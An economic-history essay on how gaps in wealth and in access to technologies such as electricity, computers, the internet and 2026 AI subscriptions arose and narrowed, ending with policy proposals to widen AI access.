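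The historian William Rubinstein identified the richest people in Britain by working through the largest estates in the probate records. The Economic History Society's *Britain's inter-war super-rich, the 1928/9 'millionaire list'* reports his finding that the greatest landowners were richer than the richest businessmen until 1914, if not later. By 1928 the richest man in Britain was Sir John Ellerman, a shipping magnate whose father, an immigrant corn broker, had left £600 when he died in 1871. The Dukes of Bedford and Westminster were only seventh and eighth on the list of top incomes. War contributed to this change, since inflation, taxes and a slump in farming hurt the landowners while some industrialists did very well.

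The greatest industrial fortunes took roughly a century and a half after Arkwright's patent to overtake the greatest landed ones. Many historians date the aristocracy's decline to the 1870s, when cheap imported grain cut the value of farmland. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) challenges that date using all the peers' probate records that could be found. Peers' average wealth did not fall in the late nineteenth century, even relative to other people's, and serious decline began only with the Second World War. Between the wars, the average stayed up partly because governments had given titles to businessmen who were much richer than the old landed peers. Over time, the holders of old and new titles became equally wealthy.

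This evidence conflicts less with Rubinstein's than it seems to, because he compared the very largest fortunes, while the peerage study measures averages. The elite admitted businessmen but kept its form, much as in seventeenth-century Savoy, where the Duke sold titles to rich lawyers and merchants. However, probate records miss much of the property that families held in trusts, so they probably understate how much the old landed families still had.

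### Rich surnames

Clark and Cummins (2015), in *Intergenerational wealth mobility in England, 1858-2012*, studied how long families stayed rich by comparing what 18,869 people with rare surnames owned when they died. Nearly everyone who shared a name as rare as Bazalgette was probably related, so the economists could treat each name as one family without tracing every birth and marriage. Many of the rich names came from a list of people who died between 1809 and 1839 leaving at least £100,000.

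Clark and Cummins measured persistence with an elasticity, as Barone and Mocetti did for Florence. In a 2014 draft of the study, they estimated the elasticity between fathers and their children at 0.43 to 0.50, so a father 10 percent richer than average would typically have a child 4 to 5 percent richer than average. For whole surname groups, the elasticity from one generation to the next was about 0.75 and changed little over the period.

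Their explanation is that wealth $w$ has a lasting part, $x$, which reflects a family's underlying status, and a part due to luck, $e$:

$$w_t = x_t + e_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = b\,x_t + u_t$$

Here $b$ is how strongly status passes to the next generation, and $u$ is a random change. A father may be rich through luck that his child does not inherit, so comparing fathers with children makes status look less persistent than it is. Averaging over everyone with the same surname cancels most of the luck and gives a more accurate estimate of $b$.

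The difference grows over time. If the true elasticity were 0.45, the descendants of a family ten times as rich as a typical one would be about 10 percent richer than typical after four generations, since $10^{0.45^4} \approx 1.1$. At 0.75, they would still be about twice as rich. The surnames that were richest in 1858–1887 were still well above average in wealth in 1999–2012, despite two world wars and decades of heavy inheritance taxes.

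Because the data begin in 1858, they cannot show whether the first factories sped up or slowed down the turnover of rich families. In a companion paper, *Surnames and Social Mobility*, Clark and Cummins (2013) traced surnames among students at Oxford and Cambridge since the Middle Ages and found that families had passed down status at a similar rate for centuries, before and after industrialization. If that is right, machinery did little to slow or speed up social mobility in England. But attendance at two universities is a narrow measure of status, since an industrialist could become very rich without sending anyone there. Surname averages also capture anything a whole group shares, such as religion or region, so 0.75 may overstate how much individual parents pass on.

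### Strikes, riots and the vote

Factory owners needed workers to run their mills, which gave the workers some leverage, although AI might weaken this kind of leverage in future. In 1842, strikers in Lancashire stopped the mills by pulling the plugs out of the steam boilers. But the law was against workers for a long time. Parliament banned unions in 1799 and 1800, allowed them again in 1824, and tightly limited strikes from 1825. Unions gained secure legal status only in the 1870s. Acemoglu and Johnson note that fewer than a tenth of British men could vote before 1832.

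Workers who had no vote could still frighten those who did, by protesting and breaking machines. In August 1819 a crowd of perhaps 60,000, many of them angry about weavers' wages, gathered in Manchester to demand parliamentary reform, and cavalry charged it, killing several people. In 1830 farm labourers in southern England smashed the threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. The Reform Act of 1832 gave seats to industrial towns such as Manchester and extended the vote to middle-class men, including many factory owners. The Act of 1867 added many urban workers and roughly doubled the electorate. The Act of 1884 extended similar rules to the countryside, after which about 60 percent of men could vote. No women could vote in parliamentary elections until 1918.

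In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argued that the elite extended the vote to prevent a revolution. The elite could have offered higher wages or poor relief instead, but the poor had little reason to trust concessions that the elite could take back once the unrest passed. The vote was harder to take back, and it gave workers a lasting say over taxes and spending. The argument fits the 1832 Reform Act well. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places near the threshing-machine riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831.

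Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) proposed a rival explanation, that most of the elite wanted a wider electorate. When few people voted, politicians won by handing out favours to small groups. With more voters, favours became too expensive, and politicians had to compete by offering things that benefited everyone, such as clean water and sewers, which the crowded new cities badly needed. This explanation fits the later reforms better, since there were large marches in 1884 but nothing like the violence of 1830–1831. The parties also hoped to win over the new voters, which helps explain why a Conservative government passed the Act of 1867.

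Extending the vote changed the distribution of wealth slowly. Inheritance tax stayed below 2 percent, even for millionaires, until the 1880s, and the richest 1 percent still owned around 70 percent of personal wealth in the years before 1914. Their share began to fall only with the First World War, thirty years after most men had gained the vote.

### Electricity on American farms

Governments can also close a gap in access directly, as the United States did with electricity. By 1930 most city homes had power, but most farms did not. Power companies saw little profit in spending over $1,000 a mile on a line to reach two or three customers, so farmers who wanted power often had to pay for the line themselves.

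President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935. The Rural Electrification Act of 1936 made it permanent and authorized 25-year loans, at roughly the government's own borrowing rate, to bring power to rural people "who are not receiving central station service". Most of the borrowers were cooperatives that farmers set up and owned. The Act also allowed loans for the house wiring and appliances that families needed to use the power.

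About a third of American farms had electricity in 1940, more than three-quarters in 1950 and well over 90 percent by 1955. Farms reached the level of 1930s towns about twenty years late, using loans that most of the cooperatives repaid.

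## Computing, from mainframes to the internet

In 1964 International Business Machines (IBM), which supplied most of the world's computers, announced the System/360, a new family of machines. Rents ran from $2,700 a month for a basic set-up to $115,000 for a large one. The median American family earned about $6,600 that year, so one month's rent for the cheapest set-up was about what that family earned in five months. IBM only rented out its machines until an antitrust settlement in 1956, and most customers kept renting afterwards. Its customers were mainly government departments, universities, banks, insurers and large manufacturers.

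Time-sharing let people use a computer without renting all of it. The machine switched between dozens of users so quickly that each seemed to have it to themselves. Dartmouth College opened such a system to its students in 1964, and companies soon sold computer time by the hour over telephone lines. In 1968 the mothers' club of a private school in Seattle spent the proceeds of a rummage sale on a terminal and computer time. Bill Gates, who later co-founded Microsoft, was one of the pupils who learned to program on it.

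Smaller machines made it possible to own a computer. In 1965 the Digital Equipment Corporation sold its PDP-8, an early minicomputer, for $18,000, which a laboratory or a medium-sized factory could afford. In 1981 IBM's first personal computer cost $1,565 without a disk drive or a screen, less than a month's income for the median family. IBM had built it from other companies' parts and used Microsoft's operating system, so rivals could soon sell compatible machines.

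Competition and better chips then cut prices fast. *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (Krueger, 1991) cites an estimate that the price of a personal computer of given quality fell by 28 percent a year between 1982 and 1988, after inflation. At that rate, a family that waited from 1982 to 1988 could buy the same computing power for about a seventh of the price. A family that bought in 1982 and couldn't afford a replacement fell behind at the same pace.

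### The digital divide

The Census Bureau asked American households whether they had a computer and, later, whether they were online at home:

| Year | Had a computer | Had internet access |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 8% | – |
| 1997 | 37% | 18% |
| 2000 | 51% | 42% |
| 2021 | 95% | 90% |

The 2021 figure for computers includes smartphones and tablets, which many poorer households have instead of a desktop or laptop.

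It took half a century after the first commercial computers appeared for half of American homes to have one. Later technologies spread much faster. Easy-to-use web browsers appeared in 1993, and half of households were online by 2001. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and more than half of American adults had a smartphone by 2013.

Richer households went online first. In 1998, according to the US Commerce Department, 60 percent of households with incomes of at least $75,000 had internet access at home, compared with 7 percent of those with less than $15,000. By 2000 the figures were 78 and 13 percent. The gap widened from 53 to 65 percentage points, although access grew proportionally faster among the poor. Gaps measured in percentage points often widen midway through a technology's spread and close only when nearly all the rich have adopted it.

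The gap in internet use between rich and poor Americans mostly closed. The Pew Research Center, a polling organization, found that in 2000, 81 percent of adults in households earning $75,000 or more used the internet, at home or elsewhere, compared with 34 percent of those in households earning under $30,000. By 2021, the figures were 99 and 86 percent. The remaining gap was mostly in quality. In 2021, only 57 percent of the poorer group had broadband at home, compared with 92 percent of the richer group, and about a quarter of the poorer group went online only through a smartphone, which makes it harder to write a job application or do homework. The gap between countries is still very wide. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 93 percent of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2024, compared with 27 percent in low-income countries.

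### Satellite navigation and encryption

Markets created most of these gaps. In two cases, the American government deliberately created one by giving the public or foreigners a weaker version of a technology than it kept for itself or its citizens.

The Global Positioning System (GPS) lets a receiver calculate its position by timing radio signals from several satellites. From 1990 the US Air Force deliberately added small, changing errors to the timing of the civilian signal. Military receivers could remove these errors with secret keys. Civilian receivers were accurate to about 100 metres, which was enough for a ship at sea but not enough to place a car on the right street.

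The restriction soon caused trouble for the government itself. During the Gulf War of 1990–91 the army had too few military receivers, so soldiers carried civilian ones, and the Air Force had to switch the errors off. Engineers also found a way to cancel the errors by placing a receiver at a surveyed spot, measuring how wrong each satellite's signal was, and broadcasting the correction to receivers nearby. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, so one branch of the government was spending money to undo what another was doing.

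President Bill Clinton ended the deliberate errors in GPS signals on 1 May 2000, and civilian receivers became accurate to within 10 to 20 metres overnight. The White House cited the benefit to civilian users around the world. The government was able to make the change because the military had shown that it could deny the signal to an enemy in one region without degrading it for everyone else.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export software without a special licence only if its keys were no longer than about 40 bits. Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web, therefore made a 128-bit version for North Americans and a 40-bit version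 for everyone else.

In August 1995 a researcher in France, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two supercomputers. A 128-bit key has $2^{88}$ times as many possibilities, so the same equipment would have needed more than $10^{24}$ years. Foreign shoppers and banks had good reason to want stronger encryption, and foreign firms were willing to sell it. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American campaigners also used the controls' exemption for printed books. They published the source code of an encryption program called PGP as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

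In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges held that the export licensing rules for encryption violated the right to free speech as applied to source code, although the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. American software companies were also complaining of lost sales, and online commerce needed secure payments. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of retail encryption of any strength after a one-time review, except to a few countries. Software continued to support the weaker export-grade keys long afterwards, and in 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites, including American ones, into using them.

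Both restrictions lasted about a decade or less in their strictest form. The government dropped them once outsiders had found substitutes and the commercial cost was clear. For GPS, it also had another way to protect its military advantage.

### What computers did to pay

Once almost anyone could buy a computer, the gains depended more on what people could do with one. Allen, whose work on factory wages appears above, finds that after about 1970 the average real wage was flat for decades and wage inequality rose, as in the early Industrial Revolution. American employees' average income has barely risen since 1973. In Britain, wages grew through the 1970s and 1980s before growth gradually stopped. Allen attributes the pattern to demand moving from manufactured goods to services while robots and computers replaced well-paid factory jobs. The new service jobs either required advanced education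 and paid well, or required little training and paid badly. He thinks imports from countries such as China played a smaller role.

As with Engels' pause, how flat wages look depends on the price index and on what counts as pay. Counting health insurance and other benefits raises measured growth. The rise in inequality among workers is harder to dispute. American college graduates earned 38 percent more than high-school graduates in 1979 and 55 percent more in 1989.

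Krueger asked whether computers were the reason. He used two large government surveys, from October 1984 and October 1989, that asked workers whether they used a computer at work. The share who did rose from 25 to 37 percent. Use spread faster among the educated, so the gap between college and high-school graduates widened from 22 to 29 points. He then estimated an equation for the wage $W$ of each worker $i$:

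$$\ln W_i = X_i\beta + \alpha C_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $C_i$ is 1 if the worker uses a computer and 0 otherwise, $X_i$ covers characteristics such as education, experience and union membership, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. A value of $\alpha$ means that computer users earn a fraction $e^\alpha - 1$ more than similar workers. With nothing in $X_i$, the estimate of $\alpha$ for 1989 was 0.325, or a premium of 38 percent. Adding personal characteristics cut the premium to 21 percent, adding broad occupations cut it to 18 percent, and using detailed occupations and industries cut it to about 11 percent.

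Krueger settled on a wage premium of 10 to 15 percent for computer use, and calculated that the spread of computers explained between a third and a half of the rise in the return to education during the 1980s. But his estimate shrank each time he accounted for another factor, and it might have shrunk further if he could have accounted for more. Email was the best-paid computer use in his data, and he suspected that this was because senior executives used it.

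DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, tested that suspicion with three large surveys of German workers that covered many tools besides computers. German computer users earned a premium much like the American one. So did people who used calculators, telephones, pens or pencils, and people who sat down to work. Since nearly everyone can use a pencil, the pencil premium of more than 10 percent can't be a reward for a scarce skill. More likely, employers give pencils to people in well-paid desk jobs, and the same may be true of computers.

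*The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007) repeated the exercise with a later wave of the German survey and found that the pencil effect had disappeared. That weakens the comparison, but it doesn't show that Krueger's premium was a return to computer skills. The timing of the rise in inequality also fits his account poorly. *Computers and the Wage Structure* (Handel, 2000) found that most of the growth in American inequality since 1979 came in the early 1980s, but by Krueger's figures fewer than one workplace in ten had a personal computer in 1984. However, David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Krueger concluded that computers may explain 30 to 50 percent of the extra growth in demand for skilled workers since 1970, according to the NBER summary *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*

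The best evidence that computing favoured educated workers comes from Norway, where parliament decided in the late 1990s to give the whole country broadband at a uniform price. Limited money, mountains and fjords slowed the work, so the country's 428 municipalities got connected at different times. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, matched the roll-out between 2001 and 2007 to official records of workers and firms to see how wages and output changed as each municipality's coverage grew. Places that got broadband early had not been growing faster beforehand, which makes it less likely that some other boom explains the results.

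By 2007, college graduates earned 1.8 percent more per hour than they would have without the broadband expansion, and everyone else earned 0.6 percent less. The loss was statistically reliable only for people who had not finished high school. Their wages fell by about 1 percent as coverage went from zero to full, while their employment hardly changed. Akerman and colleagues think broadband helped people whose jobs involved solving problems and handling information, and replaced some of the routine work that less educated people did.

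Wages understate the effect because employers kept most of the gain. In the short run, only about a fifth of the increase in graduates' productivity reached their pay. The firms that took up broadband fastest were larger or more productive than average, and they already had more graduates and used more computers. These firms resemble the towns with mechanical clocks that got printing presses early. The government had equalized the price and supply of broadband, but firms that were already ahead could do more with it.

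### Superstar firms

The same pattern appears in market shares. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor et al., 2020) uses censuses of American businesses from 1982 to 2012 to measure the share of each industry's sales that went to its four largest firms. On average, that share rose from 15 to 30 percent in retail and from 38 to 43 percent in manufacturing. It also rose in the other sectors the paper covers.

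These firms are more productive than their rivals and spend a smaller share of their revenue on wages. When sales move to them, labour's share of the economy falls, even if no firm cuts its own wage share. Autor and his co-authors found that this shift between firms explained most of the decline in labour's share. Concentration rose most in industries where technology was advancing fastest, which suggests many leading firms grew by outperforming their rivals. They also warned that firms that grow this way may later use their position to keep others out.

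In *Information Technology and Industry Concentration* (2020), the economist James Bessen attributes the leaders' advantage to software that large firms build for their own use and do not sell. His best-known example is Walmart, the American retailer. In the 1980s it connected its stores by satellite and built systems that tracked each sale and passed the data to suppliers, so it could stock more kinds of goods and restock them faster. Competitors could buy the same computers and hire programmers, but Walmart's system was not for sale, and copying it would have meant reorganizing their stores, warehouses and contracts around it.

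Bessen measured the use of proprietary systems by the share of an industry's workforce who were software developers and systems analysts, leaving out industries that make information technology for sale. Industries with a larger share became more concentrated, and their four largest firms gained most. He estimated that proprietary systems, on which American firms were spending about $250 billion a year, accounted for most of the growth in concentration.

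*Declining Industrial Disruption* (2020), by Bessen and three colleagues, measured turnover directly, because a larger market share does not show that the same firms stay on top. It calculated the chance that a firm among the top four in its industry would lose its place in a given year. That chance rose for several decades after 1970, a period that included the spread of the minicomputer and the PC, then fell sharply after 2000. Software spending by leading firms rose rapidly at about the same time, and firms that spent more on it were harder to overtake. Computing therefore seems to have made leading firms easier to displace while everyone was buying the same new machines, but harder to displace once the leaders had systems of their own.

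Computing may not fully explain the dominance of large firms. Leading firms also bought potential rivals, and American regulators seldom stopped them. Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann (2024) found that the largest 1 percent of American corporations held about 70 percent of corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97 percent by the 2010s, so concentration was rising long before companies had computers. A few firms have also opened their private systems to others. In 2006 Amazon began renting out its computing infrastructure and warehouses, which gave small companies access to tools that only a very large company could have built. But Amazon set the terms and competed with many of the sellers who used its warehouses.

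### The richest Americans

In *Family, Education, and Sources of Wealth Among the Richest Americans, 1982-2012*, Kaplan and Rauh researched how each person on the *Forbes* lists of the 400 richest Americans for 1982, 1992, 2001 and 2011 had grown up, and who had founded the business behind the fortune. Between 1982 and 2011, the share who were the first generation of their family to run that business rose from 40 to 69 percent, and the share who had grown up rich fell from 60 to 32 percent. Most of the change had happened by 2001.

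The newcomers rarely grew up poor. In both 1982 and 2011, about a fifth of the people on the list had grown up with little or no money. The share from upper-middle-class families grew, and included Gates, whose father had co-founded a law firm. Kaplan and Rauh think that having some family money helped mainly because it bought a good education, though they could not tell whether the benefit came from the skills or the connections.

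Computing caused only part of this turnover. Computer businesses were behind 3 percent of the fortunes in 1982 and 12 percent in 2011, when those fortunes made up 20 percent of the list's wealth. Finance and retail also gained places, while energy and property lost them. Kaplan and Rauh argue that information technology helped finance and retail too, by letting talented investors and retailers operate on a much larger scale. The claim is plausible, but testing it is much harder than counting software founders.

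The list became more open while the gap between the very rich and everyone else grew. Adjusted for inflation, the 400 were worth seven times as much in 2011 as in 1982.

Korom, Lutter and Beckert (2017), in *The enduring importance of family wealth*, followed everyone who appeared on the list between 1982 and 2013. They also found more self-made entrants, but heirs were less likely than founders to drop off, other things being equal, and people with relatives on the list were even less likely to do so. Heirs tended to slide slowly down the ranking, while founders rose faster. They attribute heirs' persistence on the list to families' control of companies and access to expert financial advice. Zheng (2021) nevertheless notes that few households stay on the list for long.

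Dropping off the list exaggerates how much a family has lost. The fortune needed to make the list rose so quickly that a family whose wealth only kept up with inflation could fall off while still extremely rich.

The self-made share of the *Forbes* 400 seems to have levelled off. In 2025 it was 71 percent by *Forbes*'s definition, according to Graphic Online, although more than 80 percent of the women on the list had inherited their money. The 71 percent is close to Kaplan and Rauh's figure for 2011, though their definition differs a little. It is also a weaker sign of recent turnover than it seems, because a founder who joined the list in the 1980s and never left still counts as self-made.

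By 2026 the *Forbes* 400 were worth a record $8 trillion, and 20 of them held half of it, according to the Russian news agency Prime (2026), which cited *Forbes*. The richest newcomer that year was OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, with more than $25 billion, according to Forbes Türkiye's *Forbes 400’ün en zengin yeni üyesi* (2026).

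## Subscription and usage prices for AI models

Anyone with a phone can use a recent AI model for free, and about $20 a month buys a better plan from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the three leading American developers. The table shows their American consumer plans in late 2026. Google's prices come from its *Get more out of Gemini* in early December, and Anthropic's come from the IntuitionLabs (2025) guide, as updated on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's Pro prices date from mid-November.

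| Monthly price | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | GPT-6 | Sonnet and Haiku | A model Google selects |
| $5 to $8 | Go: more use than the free plan | – | Plus: Hydrogen, with twice the free plan's use |
| $20 | Plus: some use of GPT-6 Astra | Pro: adds Opus, with Fable at extra cost | Pro: adds Neon, with four times the free plan's use |
| $100 | Pro: adds GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra | Max: includes Fable, with 5 times Pro's use | Ultra: adds Carbon, with 5 times Pro's use |
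| $200 | Pro: more use | Ultra: 10 times Pro's use | Ultra: 20 times Pro's use |
| $500 | Pro: the most use, and the fastest Astra | – | – |

Anthropic subscribers who pay ten times as much get ten times the use. Google's $200 plan costs ten times as much as its $20 plan but allows twenty times the use. ChatGPT's cheapest plans, Free and Go, could include advertisements as of September 2026, according to Toolradar, a site that tracks software prices.

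Someone who buys a book owns it, but a company can change what a subscription includes. In late September, OpenAI announced that its $200 plan would include a smaller allowance for long tasks and programming at the same price. By mid-November, it had doubled the smaller allowance to match the old one.

Companies can pay by the seat. OpenAI charges businesses $20 to $25 a month for a standard seat and $100 to $125 for one that allows more use, and Anthropic's prices for teams are similar. Google's office software with AI built in starts at $14 a seat. Large organizations often pay for what they use instead. OpenAI bills some enterprise customers by the token, and Anthropic charges its usage-based enterprise customers the same rates for Fable that it charges software developers.

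Those rates vary widely between models. The next table gives prices in dollars per million tokens. OpenAI's prices are from its *Flagship models* on 21 November 2026, Fable's are from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* on the same date, and Google's December prices are from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The other Claude prices are from IntuitionLabs.

| Model | Input | Output |
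|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | from 0.10 | from 0.50 |

An introductory offer halved the price of Carbon until 30 November. Some people also pay more than others for the same text, because languages that are rare in the training text usually need more tokens per sentence.

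### Why every answer costs money

Once Microsoft had written its operating system, supplying another customer cost it little more than the price of a disk. An AI company also pays up front, to train its model, but then it pays again for every answer. Its chips must run a calculation using billions of the model's parameters for each token they produce. A chip can work on many requests at once, but beyond a certain limit the company must buy more chips or make customers wait. In this respect, using AI is more like renting time on a 1960s mainframe than buying software for a PC.

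The price lists reflect this shortage of capacity. OpenAI discounts its newest Astra by 30 percent for customers who can wait up to two hours for an answer, and by 40 percent for those who can wait up to eight. The fastest service costs three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027. Anthropic gives Max and Ultra subscribers priority when demand is high.

List prices differ from the cost of running a model because they also have to cover training, staff and any profit. The companies do not publish what an answer costs them, but the cost is high enough to affect which products they can sell for a flat fee. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reported a forecast that a $20 plan could soon cover its costs using models that had been near the frontier a little earlier. According to the same article, the most advanced models would probably stay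 much more expensive to run, so companies might sell them only by the token.

### A day of heavy use

Much of an agent's bill comes from rereading, because at every step the agent sends the model a record of what it has done so far. Companies store that record and charge much less for reading it again. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens to reread stored input, a twentieth of the price of new input, but $10 per million for new input that it stores.

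Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps in a day. At each step it rereads 100,000 stored tokens, takes in and stores 5,000 new ones, and writes 1,000. In dollars, one step costs

$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 0.40 + 5{,}000 \times 10 + 1{,}000 \times 40}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.13$$

The day costs $130, and ten such agents cost $1,300. Without the stored-token discount, each agent would cost $880.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, cites an estimate that a $200 plan provides about $2,500 worth of use a month at list price. That would run one of these agents for 19 days, or all ten for less than two. Parekh also describes a real research run inside Anthropic that produced 31 million tokens in 36 hours, worth about $1,250 at the list price of the top public models. A $200 plan used to its limit would have produced about 3 million in that time. He estimates that a typical subscriber uses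 only about a fifth of the limit, which helps explain how companies can offer so much for a flat fee.

The value of a $200 plan is uncertain. The $2,500 estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. In June 2026, according to TechSpot, SemiAnalysis had run long tasks on each plan until it reached the weekly limits, and found that $200 could buy up to $14,000 worth of use from OpenAI or $8,000 from Anthropic. Both companies have changed their prices and allowances since, but it isn't clear how much of the difference those changes explain. Even $2,500 is more than twelve times the price of the plan. The software developer Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, found that he had used $2,180 worth of tokens in 30 days on two plans costing $100 each.

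Individual subscribers who use their plans heavily pay far less per token than a large company that pays list prices, but the company can keep buying more tokens.

A $200-a-month plan costs $2,400 a year. The median American household income was $83,730 in 2024, according to the Census Bureau, so the plan would take 2.9 percent of it. In Zambia, the World Bank estimated that 64 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2022, or less than $785 a year. The plan would cost more than three times what the median Zambian lives on, and more than 60 percent of the combined budget of a household of five living at that line. Even a $20-a-month plan would take more than 30 percent of the median person's budget. The true Zambian shares are higher, because the World Bank's dollars are adjusted for Zambia's low prices and the price of a foreign subscription is not.

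### Who pays and who uses AI

Only about one in eighteen weekly ChatGPT users paid for it in mid-2026. Business spending is also concentrated. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2026 that the top tenth of customers accounted for most of the revenue from selling models by the token. Meta was spending at least $50,000 a year per employee at list price, about twenty times the cost of a $200-a-month plan. Yet SemiAnalysis estimated that Meta provided only 3 to 5 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

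Use is much more widespread than payment, but it still follows income. Microsoft estimated that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the "Global North", roughly the rich countries, used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 percent in the rest of the world. In the first half of the year, the shares were 22.9 and 13.1 percent. The gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, but the richer group's share was about 1.75 times the poorer group's in both periods. These figures are approximate because Microsoft bases them on data from its own products, adjusted for how many people use those products.

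Anthropic's September 2025 usage study found larger differences. Relative to working-age population, Israel used Claude about seven times as much as the world average, while India used it about a quarter as much and Nigeria a fifth as much. A country with 1 percent more income per person typically had 0.7 percent more use per person. If that relationship holds across the whole range, a country with ten times the income per person would use Claude about five times as much per person, since $10^{0.7} \approx 5$. Claude is popular with programmers, so these figures probably overstate the gap for AI in general.

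The same study found that use was also higher in American states with higher incomes. Anthropic's January 2026 update showed the states converging fast enough to reach equal use per person in two to five years if the trend continued.

ChatGPT has spread more evenly. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, found in 2025 that its use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Sharp and colleagues attribute its rapid growth in poorer countries to its conversational interface, which needs less technical skill than earlier AI tools. Such growth would be unexpected if price were the main obstacle, though a country that started from a small base can still be far behind.

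### Lack of money, know-how or interest

Free plans have not removed most of the gaps in basic use of AI, which suggests that cost is not the main reason people avoid it. The Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 52 percent of American adults with a postgraduate degree had tried ChatGPT, compared with 18 percent of those with a high school education or less, though both groups could use it for free. Among ChatGPT users, Chatterji and colleagues found that 48 percent of messages from people with some graduate education were for work, compared with 37 percent from people without a bachelor's degree.

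The same is true in Europe. The EU's statistics office found that 47 percent of Estonians aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025, compared with 20 percent of Italians, although average incomes are higher in Italy. The two countries also differ in schooling, age and the kinds of jobs people do, and any of these could matter more than the price of a subscription.

Some people who could use AI prefer not to. In a Pew survey reported by Axios, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, and only 16 percent expected it to benefit society over the next 20 years. Sharp and colleagues point out that people may have ethical or practical reasons not to use agents, so not every difference in use comes from a barrier.

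Money matters more for agents than for chatbots. Anthropic's free plan does not include the programming agent Claude Code or the features for scheduling tasks and doing long research. A person who wants an agent to work all day needs a subscription and must know which jobs to give it and how to check the results. These requirements may be why agents have spread far less than chatbots.

### The same Coke for everyone

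In 1975 the artist Andy Warhol praised America because rich and poor people bought many of the same things. Warhol wrote that the president drank Coca-Cola and that "no amount of money can get you a better Coke" than the one a poor man drinks on the corner.

In much of the AI market, everyone pays the same price for the same model. A student or a billionaire can send a 20,000-token draft to Claude Fable 5.2 and get 5,000 tokens of criticism back for 36 cents. Subscribers could use the model from its launch in November 2026. Few earlier technologies were this accessible so early. Early printed books, cotton mills and mainframe computers cost months or even decades of ordinary pay.

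The comparison has limits, because a rich customer can pay for faster answers and some models are not for sale to the public. But the largest gap is in how much AI people can use. A billionaire can drink only so much Coke but might gain a great deal from directing a thousand agents. Sharp and colleagues compare using many agents to managing a workforce, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand agents on one project.

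How much the extra agents add depends on the task. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the attempts are independent, and the user can recognize a correct answer. Then the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For an easy task with $p = 0.9$, a second attempt raises the chance of success from 90 to 99 percent, so a small budget is nearly as good as a large one. For a hard problem with $p = 0.05$, the chance of success is 64 percent after 20 attempts and more than 99 percent after 100. If each attempt is a day's work for the agent described above, one attempt costs $130 and 100 cost $13,000. A student and a billionaire would be using the same model at the same price, but only the billionaire could afford enough attempts to expect to solve the problem.

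The formula exaggerates the value of a large budget because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes and many problems have no easy test for a correct answer. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents helped more on harder tasks. They expect basic systems to become widely available but access to the most valuable uses to remain unequal.

Warhol's comparison therefore fits best where people use AI for themselves, such as to understand a medical letter or learn algebra, and one good answer is enough. It fits badly in contests such as patent races and lawsuits, where people need to do better than someone else.

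### Proposals to widen access

The simplest way to widen access is to make plans cheaper, and AI companies already do some of this. OpenAI introduced its Go plan in India in 2025 at 399 rupees a month, under $5, and later offered it there free for a year. Anthropic gives eligible nonprofits a discount. Governments can also pay for access. Estonia began a programme in 2025 to provide AI tools to 20,000 secondary-school pupils and train their teachers.

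Cheaper plans would give people better models and more use, but wouldn't teach them how to use AI, so the training may be the more valuable half of Estonia's programme. The cost would also recur every year, whereas a power line to a farm lasted for decades once a government loan had paid for it. A $20-a-month plan for each of about 270 million American adults would cost $65 billion a year at list price. A government could surely negotiate a lower price, especially since many people would hardly use the plan, but it would also pay for millions of people who have no interest in AI or already subscribe.

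Training programmes teach people how to use AI. Axios reported that the US Labor Department published a national AI literacy framework in February 2026, and that several AI companies in June helped raise $500 million to retrain workers. But the tools change every few weeks, so courses can quickly go out of date, and people who use the tools daily keep learning faster than those who took one course.

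Public compute is computing capacity that a government provides or subsidizes. The United States has run a pilot programme since 2024 that gives researchers free computing time. India rents out tens of thousands of AI chips for about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour each. Public compute lets universities and start-ups run large experiments without a large company's budget, and it could support open-weight models that no company can withdraw. It does little for people who have never trained or set up a model.

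A tax on tokens would raise money rather than provide access. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose that companies pay the government a percentage of what they bill customers for tokens, mainly to replace the tax revenue that governments would lose if AI took over much of the work people now do. The tax would go to the country where people use the model rather than the one that hosts it, so Zambia would collect tax on the use of an American model in Zambia.

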